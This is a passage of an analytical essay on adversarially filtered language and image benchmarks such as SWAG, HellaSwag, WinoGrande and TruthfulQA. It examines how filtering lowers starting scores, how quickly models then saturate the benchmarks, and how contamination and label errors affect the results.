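Training on SWAG raised the score of each of the three pretrained models by about 18 points. SWAG's builders invited this form of targeting by publishing a training set. It accounts for a good part of BERT's final score but hardly any of its lead over the earlier models. BERT-Large beats GPT by about 8 points with or without the training, and ESIM+ELMo had trained on the same questions. Keeping SWAG secret might not have changed the result, because Google released BERT and SWAG's builders could have fine-tuned it on their unpublished questions and seen the same jump.

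The 18 points may not represent better common sense either. Zellers and colleagues conclude that during fine-tuning, models like BERT mostly learn to pick up statistical patterns particular to the dataset. If so, much of what BERT learned from SWAG's training questions was how to recognize text from SWAG's generator, which is of little use elsewhere.

Models can exploit some of these patterns even without that training. In *Pre-training Is (Almost) All You Need*, Tamborrino, Pellicanò and colleagues (2020) gave RoBERTa-Large, a successor to BERT, only the endings, and it chose correctly 60.6% of the time. They suggest that a model pretrained on human writing tends to assign higher probability to human-written endings than to generated ones. If so, general progress in language modeling would raise SWAG scores even if models learned nothing more about everyday events and nobody was targeting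 the benchmark.

With the context included, RoBERTa-Large scored 72.5% by their method and 76.1% by Zhou and colleagues' method. Scores without training therefore depend somewhat on how researchers turn a model's probabilities into an answer, so small differences between studies mean little.

### A starting score below the frontier

The same table shows that ESIM+ELMo's 59.2% was a poor measure of what models could do when SWAG came out. OpenAI had published GPT two months earlier, in June 2018, so SWAG cannot have influenced its design, but Zellers and colleagues did not include it among their launch models. GPT scores about as well with no SWAG training as ESIM+ELMo does when trained on the full dataset, and it reaches 78.0% after fine-tuning. Anyone who fine-tuned GPT on the day of SWAG's release could have gained 19 of the 27 points between ESIM+ELMo and BERT-Large.

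SWAG's launch score of 59.2% was a valid measurement of ESIM+ELMo. That model was not part of the committee that selected the wrong endings, so its score was not artificially low in the way a filter model's score is on items it has just failed. But 59.2% was not the limit of machine common sense in August 2018. The filtering had made SWAG hard for four shallow networks that looked mostly at style, and their near-chance accuracy did not show how a better language model would do. ESIM+ELMo already scored well above them, and GPT scored far above ESIM+ELMo. SWAG's low starting score reflected weak models, and stronger ones were already available or about to appear.

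The formula for the time to saturation can be used to estimate how much this matters. Suppose SWAG's slope was 5 and models were improving by 0.42 units a year, the pace Ho and colleagues found when they included results from before 2023. After a correction for guessing, the rise from 59.2% to 86.3% should have taken nine and a half months. It took eight weeks, which looks like a large release effect. Starting from GPT's 78.0%, the predicted time to reach 86.3% is three and a half months, and BERT appeared four months after GPT.

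The match is partly luck, because SWAG's real slope is unknown and a slope of 2 would make both predictions two and a half times as long. But whatever the slope, starting from GPT removes 63% of BERT's apparent progress in those eight weeks.

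## HellaSwag: questions filtered against BERT

After BERT saturated their SWAG dataset, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built a second one, *HellaSwag*, with BERT itself as the filter model. It kept SWAG's format of a short description followed by four possible endings. BERT-Large scored 47.3% on the finished questions, and people scored 95.6%. Sixty-seven days later, BERT's successor RoBERTa scored 85.2%.

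### Endings that people find absurd and BERT does not

HellaSwag replaced SWAG's generator of wrong endings with a fine-tuned GPT, and retrained BERT-Large from its pretrained state in every round of filtering. It kept the YouTube captions from ActivityNet, dropped the movie captions, and added 80,000 passages from the how-to site WikiHow.

The WikiHow passages were long enough to test endings of one, two and three sentences. Filtering lowered BERT-Large's accuracy to about 35% with one-sentence endings, about 40% with two sentences and about 50% with three. Guessing would give 25%. A longer ending gives GPT more chances to make a mistake that BERT can detect, but people also need those mistakes to reject the ending. Zellers and colleagues chose two sentences and called this a "Goldilocks zone", in which people find the wrong endings ridiculous but models often choose them. People scored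 93.5% on these questions and BERT-Large 41.1%. The video captions, whose endings were a third as long, fell outside this zone. BERT-Large scored only 25.5% on them, but people scored only 60%.

Crowd workers then checked the questions in several rounds, and HellaSwag replaced wrong endings that the workers considered realistic. It kept the 25,000 caption questions and 45,000 WikiHow questions on which workers agreed most. These steps raised people's score on the caption questions to 94%, but they also made those questions easier for BERT-Large, whose score rose to 51.7%. Some of BERT-Large's increase may come from its longer training before the final test.

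In one WikiHow question, the passage advises students with unfinished homework to blame technology. The right ending says that most people, including teachers, have had technical problems. BERT-Large chose an ending about flying at high speed on a plane and needing a traffic report, perhaps because planes and traffic, like laptops, are associated with technology.

The 47.3% is a less biased starting score than the result of a filtering run. It comes from BERT-Large trained again on the finished training questions and tested on separate ones, which should remove most of the regression to the mean. BERT-Large is still at a disadvantage as the filter model, because the wrong endings suit its particular weaknesses.

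BERT-Large nevertheless came first among the models tested at launch. GPT scored 41.7%, BERT-Base 40.5%, and ESIM+ELMo, the best model at SWAG's launch, only 33.3%. HellaSwag's construction used GPT to generate the wrong endings and BERT-Large to select them, which put the two highest scorers at a disadvantage. The launch results include no strong model without such a disadvantage. OpenAI had described one, GPT-2, in February 2019 but was still withholding the largest version. OpenCodePapers' *sentence completion on hellaswag*, a list of published scores, gives that version 50.9%, apparently without fine-tuning. As with SWAG, the starting score was somewhat below what the best existing model could do.

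### From 47% to 85% in 67 days

The public leaderboard kept by Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) dates each entry. These are the main ones:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| May 19, 2019 | BERT-Large | 47.3% |
| July 25, 2019 | Grover-Mega | 75.4% |
| July 25, 2019 | RoBERTa | 85.2% |
| January 19, 2020 | HighOrderGN + RoBERTa | 82.2% |
| February 7, 2020 | G-DAug-inf | 83.7% |
| March 23, 2020 | ALUM | 85.6% |
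| March 8, 2023 | GPT-4 | 95.3% |

RoBERTa closed 78% of the gap between BERT-Large and people. By the 80% rule in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, HellaSwag had saturated in 67 days, hardly longer than SWAG took. RoBERTa's entry probably combined the answers of several fine-tuned copies (an ensemble), because OpenCodePapers lists an ensemble at 85.5% and a single RoBERTa-Large at 81.7%. BERT-Large's 47.3% came from a single model, and a single RoBERTa-Large closed 71% of the gap.

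If the gains came from what new general models had learned in pretraining, we would expect the score to jump with each new model and then change little until the next. Steady work on HellaSwag itself should instead have produced a series of smaller improvements. In the eight months after RoBERTa's entry, the record rose by 0.4 points, and an entry that added extra components to RoBERTa did worse than RoBERTa's own. Grover-Mega, a model trained on news articles, was entered on the same day as RoBERTa and beat BERT-Large by 28 points, so the jump did not depend on one team's methods.

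The pattern doesn't rule out a release effect. It doesn't show why a laboratory built a general model, and hard public tests may have encouraged laboratories to train bigger ones. A team could also have designed a model with HellaSwag in mind and submitted it once, which would look the same as a jump. To judge whether that happened with RoBERTa, we need to know how its developers made their choices.

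### The tests behind RoBERTa's design

*RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) set out to replicate BERT's pretraining and measure which parts of it mattered. It concluded that BERT had been "significantly undertrained". The RoBERTa model has the same architecture as BERT-Large but was trained on ten times as much text and, judging by the reported batch sizes and step counts, for sixteen times as many sequences.

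The team compared design options on SQuAD and RACE (reading comprehension), MNLI (inference) and SST-2 (sentiment), and evaluated the finished model on GLUE, SQuAD and RACE. HellaSwag isn't among these tests. The team also dropped next-sentence prediction, the part of BERT's pretraining that most resembles HellaSwag's task, after finding that the model did as well or slightly better without it. A team trying to do well on HellaSwag would at least have had a reason to test that change on HellaSwag.

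The dates are less conclusive. Liu and colleagues do not report when they began, but the news articles in their training text run only to February 2019, so they had probably started collecting data before HellaSwag came out in May. They could still have changed their plans afterward, because pretraining was fast. On 1,024 GPUs, 100,000 steps took about a day, so the full 500,000 would have taken about five. Their GLUE leaderboard results and HellaSwag entry are both dated July 25, which suggests that they were trying a finished model on several public tests at once.

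RoBERTa's design therefore gives little sign of a release effect. General progress doesn't explain the whole jump either, because the same two models score much closer to each other on other tests. RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions from English exams in China, also has four options per question. BERT-Large scored 72.0% on RACE and RoBERTa scored 83.2%, a gain of 11 points. The gain between single models on HellaSwag was 34 points.

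Some of this difference arises because BERT-Large started closer to the ceiling on RACE. After a correction for guessing, the logit of the score rose from BERT-Large to RoBERTa by 0.72 on RACE and 1.99 on HellaSwag. If it had risen by only 0.72 on HellaSwag, RoBERTa would have scored about 60% instead of 81.7%. The remaining 22 points could come from a steeper difficulty slope, from the filter's special effect on BERT-Large, or from a release effect. A release effect is the least likely, because RoBERTa's team used RACE and not HellaSwag to make its design choices. Two models are not enough to separate the slope from the filter's effect on BERT-Large, but both of these effects result from how the benchmark's builders chose its difficulty.

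The 67-day figure also makes progress look faster than it was, because BERT was already seven months old when HellaSwag appeared. The jump from 47.3% to 81.7% covers the nine and a half months between BERT and RoBERTa. With the slope of 5 and the pace of 0.42 units a year used for SWAG, that jump should take about 11 months, which is close to the real interval, but with a slope of 2 it should take more than two years.

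### Scores missing from the plateau

The plateau on the builders' leaderboard partly reflects where researchers submitted their results. When Zellers and colleagues closed submissions in November 2024, they remarked that most people had always used the validation set anyway. Scores kept rising on a separate HellaSwag leaderboard run by the Allen Institute for AI.

*UNICORN on RAINBOW* (Lourie, Le Bras et al., 2021) reported 93.9% in March 2021. By October 2022, *Task Compass* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2022) had reached 95.94% with an ensemble of three models, just above the human score of 95.6%. HellaSwag lasted 67 days by the 80% rule, but about 41 months if saturation means matching the human score.

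Some of this later work was targeting. Lourie and colleagues combined HellaSwag with five other commonsense datasets into a collection called RAINBOW, trained a model on all six, and then fine-tuned it on each. Zhang and colleagues trained on up to 40 datasets before fine-tuning. Ghosal, Majumder and colleagues (2022), in *Two is Better than Many?*, had models judge each ending as right or wrong by itself instead of choosing among the four. These studies make it possible to compare what targeting added with what better pretrained models added:

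| Change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large instead of BERT-Large | 47.3% | 81.7% |
| DeBERTa-Large instead of RoBERTa-Large | 81.7% | 94.7% |
| Judging endings separately, with RoBERTa-Large | 81.7% | 83.6% |
| Judging endings separately, with DeBERTa-Large | 94.7% | 95.6% |
| Training on five related datasets first, with T5-Large | 82.8% | 83.0% |
| Adding 13 related datasets, with a newer DeBERTa | 95.1% | 96.1% |

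The last two rows use the validation set and the others use the test set. Replacing the pretrained model added 13 points or more each time, while the methods aimed at this kind of test added two points or less. Even the 93.9% that Lourie and colleagues reported seems to come more from the size of their model than from RAINBOW. Their model had 11 billion parameters, and RAINBOW made almost no difference on T5-Large, the smaller version with 770 million.

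We can learn less about DeBERTa from these comparisons than about RoBERTa from the development record. DeBERTa came out a year after HellaSwag, so its developers could have used HellaSwag to guide its design. If they did, some of the 13 points in its row would be a release effect.

Fine-tuned models had already reached GPT-4's level on HellaSwag before its entry in 2023, although that entry looks like a second great jump on the builders' leaderboard. GPT-4's advance was to reach that level after seeing only ten worked examples. Among the general models that OpenCodePapers lists without fine-tuning on HellaSwag, GPT-3 scored 79.3% in 2020 and PaLM 83.8% in 2022. GPT-4 scored considerably higher than both, but a leaderboard that mixes general and fine-tuned models hides the difference.

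### Why the builders expected it to last

Zellers and colleagues tried to estimate how difficult HellaSwag would be for future, stronger models by filtering WikiHow questions with weaker models and testing BERT-Large on the results. BERT-Large lost very little accuracy when the filter was SWAG's committee of shallow networks, and it reached 63% accuracy when the filter was BERT-Base. They concluded that a model stronger than the filter does better, but not well enough to solve the task.

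BERT-Large scored about 41% on WikiHow questions that it had filtered itself, but 63% when a model with a third of its parameters did the filtering. In hindsight, this 22-point gain suggested that a successor to BERT-Large might gain about as much on HellaSwag without being dramatically better in general. RoBERTa gained even more, scoring 90.9% on the WikiHow part of the test. The experiment covered only one step in model strength and did not include the human validation that later made the questions easier for BERT-Large.

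The HellaSwag paper also plotted existing models' scores against the compute used to pretrain them, and extended the trend to the human score. On that trend, matching humans would take 10⁹ hours of pretraining on a single fast GPU, or more than 100,000 years, if algorithms and hardware did not improve. RoBERTa was pretrained for five days on 1,024 GPUs, or about 120,000 GPU-hours. Its GPUs were faster than the one in the estimate, but not thousands of times faster.

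If BERT-Large took 10,000 hours on the GPU used in the estimate, a line from its score to human level at 10⁹ hours rises by about ten points for each tenfold increase in computing power. On that trend, a model with sixteen times BERT-Large's computing power would score just under 60%, but a single RoBERTa model scored 81.7%.

The trend was misleading because every model in it was at or below the filter's level. Filtering had lowered BERT-Large's score, so it beat BERT-Base by only 7 points despite having three times as many parameters, and extra computing power seemed to help very little. A model above the filter's level doesn't have this handicap, and the data didn't show how much higher it would score. The scores also came from the lower part of an S-curve, where the curve is still getting steeper. After a correction for guessing, BERT-Large was only 30% of the way from chance to perfect,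 and most of the others were much lower.

The estimate explicitly excluded algorithmic improvements, and RoBERTa had a better training recipe as well as more computing power. Zellers and colleagues also mentioned better architectures and training objectives as ways to do better than the estimate. But researchers didn't need an enormous model to approach the human score. DeBERTa-Large reached 94.7% with slightly fewer parameters than BERT-Large.

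### What the released training questions added

HellaSwag's release contributed directly to the later scores by including a training set of 39,905 questions. Tamborrino and colleagues tested RoBERTa-Large without it and got 58.8% on the validation set. Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned the model on it and got 83.9% on the same questions. The training set thus added about 25 points to RoBERTa-Large's score, more than the 18 points that SWAG's training set had added to BERT's.

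Training on HellaSwag's questions explains less of RoBERTa's lead over BERT-Large, because BERT-Large had trained on the same questions. BERT-Large still scored only 46.7% on the validation set, 12 points less than RoBERTa-Large scored without that training. But RoBERTa-Large may have learned more from the questions than BERT-Large could, in which case the training would also explain part of the lead.

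As with SWAG, a model may mostly learn from the training questions to recognize the generator's writing, in this case GPT's. HellaSwag reserves half of its test set for activities and how-to topics that do not appear in the training set. RoBERTa scored 83.1% on that half and 87.3% on familiar topics, so it clearly hadn't just memorized topics. But GPT wrote the wrong endings in both halves, so a model that had learned GPT's style would do well on both.

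*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) measures the value of the wrong endings more directly. Mistral-7B, a general language model, scored 83.2% on HellaSwag before fine-tuning and 84.7% after training on right endings alone. Training on wrong endings as well raised its score to 96.3%. It may have learned to spot GPT's mistakes. However, the same method raised its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, from 60.0% to 81.2%, so seeing wrong answers may help on multiple-choice tests in general. Either way, developers could use the published wrong endings to raise HellaSwag scores by more than 10 points without a comparable gain in a model's understanding of everyday events.

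### Contamination of later models

Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, probably does not explain RoBERTa's jump. The news text in its training data ends in February 2019, and its other sources were collections that other researchers had already described. The risk is greater for later models, because the validation questions and answers have been online since 2019 and most developers report scores on them.

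According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4's 95.3% comes from the private test set, which OpenAI did not check for contamination. GPT-4 scored 95.6% on the validation questions, which OpenAI had kept out of its training data. These nearly equal scores on private and excluded questions make it unlikely that GPT-4 had simply memorized the answers.

Removing HellaSwag from the training data doesn't remove the WikiHow articles its right endings come from, and training data that includes web pages may well include them. But longer wrong endings are a likelier explanation for the scores on WikiHow questions, because they contain more mistakes, many of which BERT-Large was too weak to detect. BERT-Large, trained on books and Wikipedia, scored 45.0% on WikiHow questions and 51.7% on captions. RoBERTa, whose training data included web pages, did better on WikiHow, with 90.9% against 74.6%,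 as did GPT-4, with 98.0% against 90.1%. But so did Grover-Mega, which was trained on news, with 81.2% against 64.8%.

### Audits of the questions

The most thorough audit of HellaSwag casts doubt on whether those mistakes have much to do with common sense. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to examine all 10,042 validation questions, and compared a sample of its judgments with those of human annotators. The model's judgments matched the annotators' about as closely as the annotators' matched one another. It found bad grammar or typos in the wrong endings of 68.6% of the questions, but in the right endings of only 24.1%. In 85.1% of the questions, at least one wrong ending contained something utterly implausible, such as a recommendation for car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl".

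That 85.1% is partly by design, since the builders wanted endings that people would find ridiculous. Chizhov and colleagues object that a wrong ending should be absurd only in light of the description before it, because a model can reject an ending that is absurd by itself without working out what would happen next. When they retested a range of models without the description, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same on average. All ten models they compared answered 18% of the questions correctly without the description.

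A capable model may understand a description and still pick the ending it would have picked without it, so the 68% doesn't mean that descriptions are useless for two-thirds of the questions. The larger 32-billion-parameter models lost around 20 points without the descriptions, so they were clearly using them. Many of the unchanged answers were wrong, which Chizhov and colleagues take as a sign that contamination isn't the main cause.

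Their results fit what Tamborrino and colleagues had found in 2020. RoBERTa-Large scored 50.8% when it was given only the endings and had not been trained on HellaSwag, which was more than BERT-Large had scored with the descriptions and the full training set. A large part of HellaSwag's difficulty in 2019 therefore came from flaws in GPT's writing that BERT-Large could not reliably detect, many of which RoBERTa could detect after pretraining alone.

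Cleaning HellaSwag would change what it tests. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes GoldenSwag, a cleaned subset that Chizhov and colleagues proposed. They now caution that strict filtering would remove most of the video captions and leave mostly how-to instructions. They also accept that HellaSwag is still somewhat informative, because the intended ending is nearly always the best of the four.

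The audit may also explain why scores stopped rising at around 95%. In 8.0% of the questions, more than one ending is acceptable, and in 1.1% the official answer isn't the best one. If a perfect model had to guess between two good endings in the 8.0%, it would lose 4 points, plus about 1 more for the wrong official answers. Its score would then be near 95%, within about a point of what people, GPT-4 and the best fine-tuned models score.

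## Experiments that change only the filter

SWAG and HellaSwag had low starting scores partly because of their filters, but neither dataset shows how models would have scored on the same questions with a different filter or none. When HellaSwag's builders tried weaker filters, the wrong endings changed too. Later researchers isolated the filter's effect better by taking a finished pool of questions, deleting the ones that were easy for a filter model, leaving the rest unchanged, and comparing scores before and after.

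### How AFLite chose WinoGrande's questions

Most of this work uses AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, introduced it to build a test of common sense. Each WinoGrande question is a sentence with a blank and two possible fillings. In one, Robert woke up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, and the model must decide which of them had less time to get ready for school. Crowd workers wrote 77,000 questions, and other workers confirmed that about 53,000 were clear and could not be answered by word association alone. AFLite then filtered them:

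1. The builders fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 questions, which they then discard. They use it to turn each of the remaining 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
2. They draw 10,000 questions at random, train a simple linear classifier to predict the right answer from the embedding, and run it on the questions it has not seen. They do this 64 times with different random draws.
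3. For each question, they calculate the share of these predictions that were right.
4. They delete the 500 questions with the highest shares, provided the share is at least 75%.
5. They go back to step 2 with the remaining questions, and stop when fewer than 500 qualify for deletion.

Filtering left 12,282 questions, about a quarter of the pool. In one deleted question, William could climb only beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones because "he" was weak, and the model had to say who "he" was. It could do so by matching the negative word "weak" to the less flattering description, without knowing anything about climbing.

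Averaging so many predictions removes much of the randomness from the filtering, but all 64 classifiers use RoBERTa's embeddings, so AFLite can still favor questions that are especially hard for RoBERTa.

On the finished WinoGrande test, where guessing gives 50%, a fully trained RoBERTa scored 79.1%, BERT scored 64.9%, and people scored 94.0%. Sakaguchi and colleagues report no score on an unfiltered test set, so we can't tell how many points the filter removed. They do report that, after training on a third dataset, RoBERTa scored 58.9% on WinoGrande and 83.1% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, the older test that inspired WinoGrande. But experts wrote the older questions and crowd workers wrote the newer ones, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

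The filter's effect is easier to see in the training data. When RoBERTa trained only on the 9,248 training questions that survived the filter, it did no better than guessing. When it trained on 10,234 questions from the full training set, which includes questions the filter deleted, it scored 74.7%, and with all 40,938 it scored 79.1%. The same model could therefore have started at about 50% or 79% on the same WinoGrande test, depending on which training questions the benchmark's builders released.

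### One dataset under three filters

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied AFLite to existing datasets. Their main example is SNLI, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Guessing gives 33% accuracy. They filtered SNLI with embeddings from three models of increasing strength, and measured human accuracy from the labels five annotators had given each question.

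| Filter | ESIM+ELMo | BERT | RoBERTa | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 91.3% | 92.6% | 88.1% |
| ESIM with simple word vectors | 61.5% | 74.7% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| BERT | 54.2% | 61.8% | 71.4% | 80.3% |
| RoBERTa | 51.9% | 57.0% | 62.6% | 77.8% |

The strongest filter lowered RoBERTa's score by 30 points and people's by 10. Filtering also cut the training set from 550,000 questions to 92,000, but the smaller size accounts for only about 4 of the 30 points RoBERTa lost. When Le Bras and colleagues cut the training set to that size at random, RoBERTa still scored 88.3%.

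The filtering procedure matters as well as the filter model. In another test, Le Bras and colleagues used a single model to delete the most predictable questions all at once instead of in rounds. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the resulting set, compared with 62.6% on the set of the same size filtered in rounds.

The table also shows how filtering can make progress look faster. RoBERTa beats BERT by 1.3 points on unfiltered SNLI and by 9.6 points on the version filtered with BERT. Le Bras and colleagues created the filtered version after both models were finished, so its release cannot have caused any of that gain. But if it had been published when BERT came out in October 2018, RoBERTa would have raised the top score from 61.8% to 71.4% by the following July, about halfway to the human score, and the new benchmark would have seemed to be driving research.

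Part of the 9.6-point gap comes from BERT's disadvantage as the filter model. That can't be the only reason, because RoBERTa also leads by 5.6 points on the version filtered with RoBERTa, where it has the disadvantage. Another reason is that both models score close to the ceiling on unfiltered SNLI, where annotators disagree about some of the labels, and deleting the easy questions allows a larger gap between their scores.

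Filtering also lowered scores on images. EfficientNet-B7, an image classifier, scored 84.4% on ImageNet, a standard test of recognizing objects in photographs. After Le Bras and colleagues used the classifier to filter the dataset, its score fell to 63.5%. When the training data was instead cut at random to the same size, its score fell only to 78.8%.

These experiments filtered the training and test questions together, which leaves two explanations for the drop. The remaining test questions may be harder, or the models may have lost the easy training examples they needed, as seems to have happened with WinoGrande.

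### Eighteen filters and four datasets

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues separated the two explanations by changing only the test questions. They trained classifiers on training examples, used them to delete easy questions from the test, and scored models that had trained on the unfiltered training set. They did this with 18 filter models, from a tiny version of BERT to the largest DeBERTa models, and tested all 18 on every filtered set. They averaged the results over repeated training and filtering runs.

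Two of the four datasets, SNLI and the similar but more varied MNLI, test inference between sentences. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, contain multiple-choice questions about everyday situations.

On the full, unfiltered MNLI set, most of the models scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the large version of DeBERTa v3, the strongest model in the study, none scored above 45%, compared with 33% for guessing. The models and their training were the same, and every question in the filtered set was also in the full set. Anyone could have published the filtered set as a new benchmark with a starting score below 45%, even though the best models had already passed 90% on the full set.

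Cosmos QA and SocialIQA became harder too, but most models still scored well above chance. Phang and colleagues suggest that models were already further from the ceiling on these datasets, so the classifiers were worse at spotting easy questions. They also used different AFLite settings for these two datasets, which may have contributed.

Models generally scored lower when the filter model was stronger. The exception was the very weakest models, whose scores rose slightly on three of the datasets. Weak models may rely on simple shortcuts. A weak filter keeps the questions on which those shortcuts fail, while a stronger filter can answer those questions and so removes them.

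Filtering affected some models more than others. When Phang and colleagues filtered a dataset with a model and then tested a fine-tuned version of the same model, that version typically fell several places in the ranking of 18. The weakest models were already at the bottom and could not fall, and no model rose. As with BERT-Large on HellaSwag, the tested version had been trained separately from the one used for filtering, so the disadvantage came from the pretrained model they shared.

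The rankings also changed from one filter to another, even when no tested model shared the filter's base. With the strongest filters, all the models scored between about 35% and 45% on MNLI and SNLI, so a few answers could move a model several places. A set filtered this hard is poor for comparing the models available when it was made, although it may become more useful once better models exist.

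Phang and colleagues saw similar patterns in questions that people had written to fool a model, both in Adversarial NLI and in a reading test from *Beat the AI* (2020). The reading test has three parts, each written against a stronger model than the last, and models generally scored lower on the later parts. Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about the method because they had only a few datasets of this kind to test.

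### Filters keep the disputed questions

A low score after filtering may partly reflect disputed labels rather than hard questions. Five annotators had labeled each MNLI test question, and on average 88.5% of their labels matched the official answer. Agreement was about 91% among the questions that AFLite deleted in its first round, but only 73.2% among those that survived the strongest filter. The lowest possible figure is 60%, because MNLI accepted a question only if at least three of the five annotators agreed.

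Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the surviving questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled. Le Bras and colleagues print SNLI examples that survived their filter. One pairs a description of an older gentleman speaking at a podium with the statement that a man is giving a speech. The official answer is that the statement neither follows from the description nor contradicts it, but many careful readers would say that it follows.

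Removing the questions a model answers correctly can sharply raise the share of questions with wrong official answers. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong official answer, and a model gives the official answer to 90% of the others but never to those 30. Removing every question where the model matches the official answer leaves 97 sound questions and all 30 bad ones. The share of bad questions rises from 3% to 24%, and a perfect model would score only 76%. This can happen in any benchmark that keeps the questions models fail, and wrong official answers later became a problem for Humanity's Last Exam.

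Bad questions lower both the starting score and the highest achievable score, so they don't necessarily make a benchmark saturate faster. Scores may instead plateau below 100%, as may have happened with HellaSwag. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) argues for addressing the weaknesses of ordinary benchmarks directly instead of filtering adversarially, and includes consistent labels among its four requirements for a good benchmark.

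### TruthfulQA's two groups of questions

*TruthfulQA* is one of the few published benchmarks with both filtered and unfiltered questions. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They tried each one on the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, and dropped those it consistently got right over several random attempts, which left 437 filtered questions. They then used that experience to write another 380 without testing them on the model.

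Lin and colleagues report each model's average truthfulness on all 817 questions and on the 380 unfiltered ones, from which the average on the filtered ones follows:

| Model | Filtered questions | Unfiltered questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters (the filter model) | 14% | 28% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 22% | 26% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 24% | 29% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 29% | 30% |
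| UnifiedQA, 2.8 billion | 40% | 38% |

The filter model scores half as high on the filtered questions as on the others, a gap of 14 points. For GPT-J, a similar model from another developer, the gap is only 5 points, and GPT-2 and UnifiedQA do about equally well on both groups. So the filtered questions are not much harder in general, and most of the 14-point gap seems specific to the model that selected them.

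The gap between filtered and unfiltered questions even depends on how the model was prompted. Lin and colleagues filtered with a standard question-and-answer prompt. When they instead told the same GPT-3 model to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, its score rose to 58% on the filtered questions and 60% on the unfiltered ones, so the gap almost disappeared. Most of the increase came from declining to answer. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%.

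The filter also affected one of TruthfulQA's best-known findings, that larger models are less truthful. Truthfulness fell from 24% to 21% between the two largest GPT-3 models tested, with 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, when the questions chosen against the largest model were included. On the unfiltered questions alone, it rose from 26% to 28%. The broader trend remains, because the smallest GPT-3 model scored 38% on the unfiltered questions and GPT-J did worse than the smaller models in its family.

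The comparison can't show how GPT-3 would have scored with no selection. The two groups contain different questions, and by the time Lin and colleagues wrote the unfiltered ones, they had learned what the model tended to get wrong. The 28% may therefore be lower than it would be on questions written without that knowledge. Nobody can repeat the filtering to check, because the original GPT-3 model is no longer available (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024, *Benchmark Inflation*). Haimes, Wenner and colleagues found that two later models of the GPT-3 type also do significantly better on the unfiltered questions, so closely related models seem to share part of the disadvantage.

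Filtering explains much less of the difficulty of TruthfulQA than of filtered MNLI. Filtering lowered the filter model's overall score on TruthfulQA from 28% to 21%, while a person scored 94%. Most of the difficulty came from the choice of subject. Lin and colleagues looked for falsehoods that people often repeat in writing, which a model trained to imitate human text will tend to repeat.

The filter also explains little of the later rise in TruthfulQA scores. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on this test after pretraining, and the large improvement came from further training on human feedback. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), GPT-4 scored 81% and Claude 78%, and Claude seemed to do about as well on one group of questions as on the other.

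Some of the later scores are also inflated. Haimes and colleagues wrote new questions to match TruthfulQA's unfiltered questions about misconceptions, and checked that models that predate TruthfulQA scored about the same on both sets. GPT-4 scored 11 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones, and the largest gap among 20 models was 16 points. TruthfulQA's publication seems to have caused this part of the rise by exposing the questions, not by making models more truthful.

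### How scores rise above the filter's level

All these experiments show that a filter can produce a low starting score. They provide less evidence about how fast the score then rises, because each study tested only the models available at one time. The closest substitute for tracking a filtered benchmark as new models come out is to rank existing models by general ability and see how their scores on a filtered set change with ability.

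In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) examined the effect of filtering in ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that the image classifier ResNet-50 had misidentified. Models that do worse than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while scores rose steeply among models that do better. Taori and colleagues call the resulting curve a "knee", and it bends at ResNet-50's level of ability. On four other new image sets that had not been filtered this way, scores rose in step with ordinary ImageNet scores, without a bend.

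Small differences between models can become large ones on the steep part of the curve. Le Bras and colleagues found that EfficientNet-B7 beat the smaller B5 by 0.7 points on ImageNet and 4.1 points on ImageNet-A. Better models also raised ImageNet-A accuracy much more than special training methods. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), which introduced ImageNet-A, reports that several techniques for making classifiers more robust left accuracy below 5%, while EfficientNet-B7 reached 20.6%.

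The knee matters for judging release effects because builders often filter with the best model they have, so the benchmark comes out just as the frontier reaches the knee. Earlier models score about equally poorly and later ones improve quickly. This change coincides with the release even if the release did not cause it. HellaSwag fits this description, with BERT-Large at the knee and RoBERTa above it.

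The knee relates scores to ability, though, and doesn't show how long models take to gain that ability. To measure that, researchers would have to filter a pool with the best model of a given date and then test each later model on both the filtered and the full set. Phang and colleagues arranged their results by filter and model strength, but their 18 models came out between 2018 and 2021, so plotting the results on the BERT-filtered sets by date could give a first curve of scores over time.

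The curve is not always steep. WinoGrande's builders filtered it with RoBERTa, one of the best models of 2019, yet scores rose slowly from RoBERTa's 79.1%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) gives the top score as 91.2%, from the same UNICORN model that did well on HellaSwag, but expresses doubt that this reflects much progress in common sense. General models without special training on WinoGrande took longer. GPT-4 reached 87.5% in 2023, according to *WinoWhat* (2025), and Gemma 2, a smaller model from 2024, scored 83.7%. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, WinoGrande has a slope of 1, compared with roughly 5 for ARC-AGI, which suggests that WinoGrande's questions vary widely in difficulty even after filtering. Its builders had also released the deleted questions as training data, so RoBERTa had already achieved much of the possible gain when the benchmark appeared.

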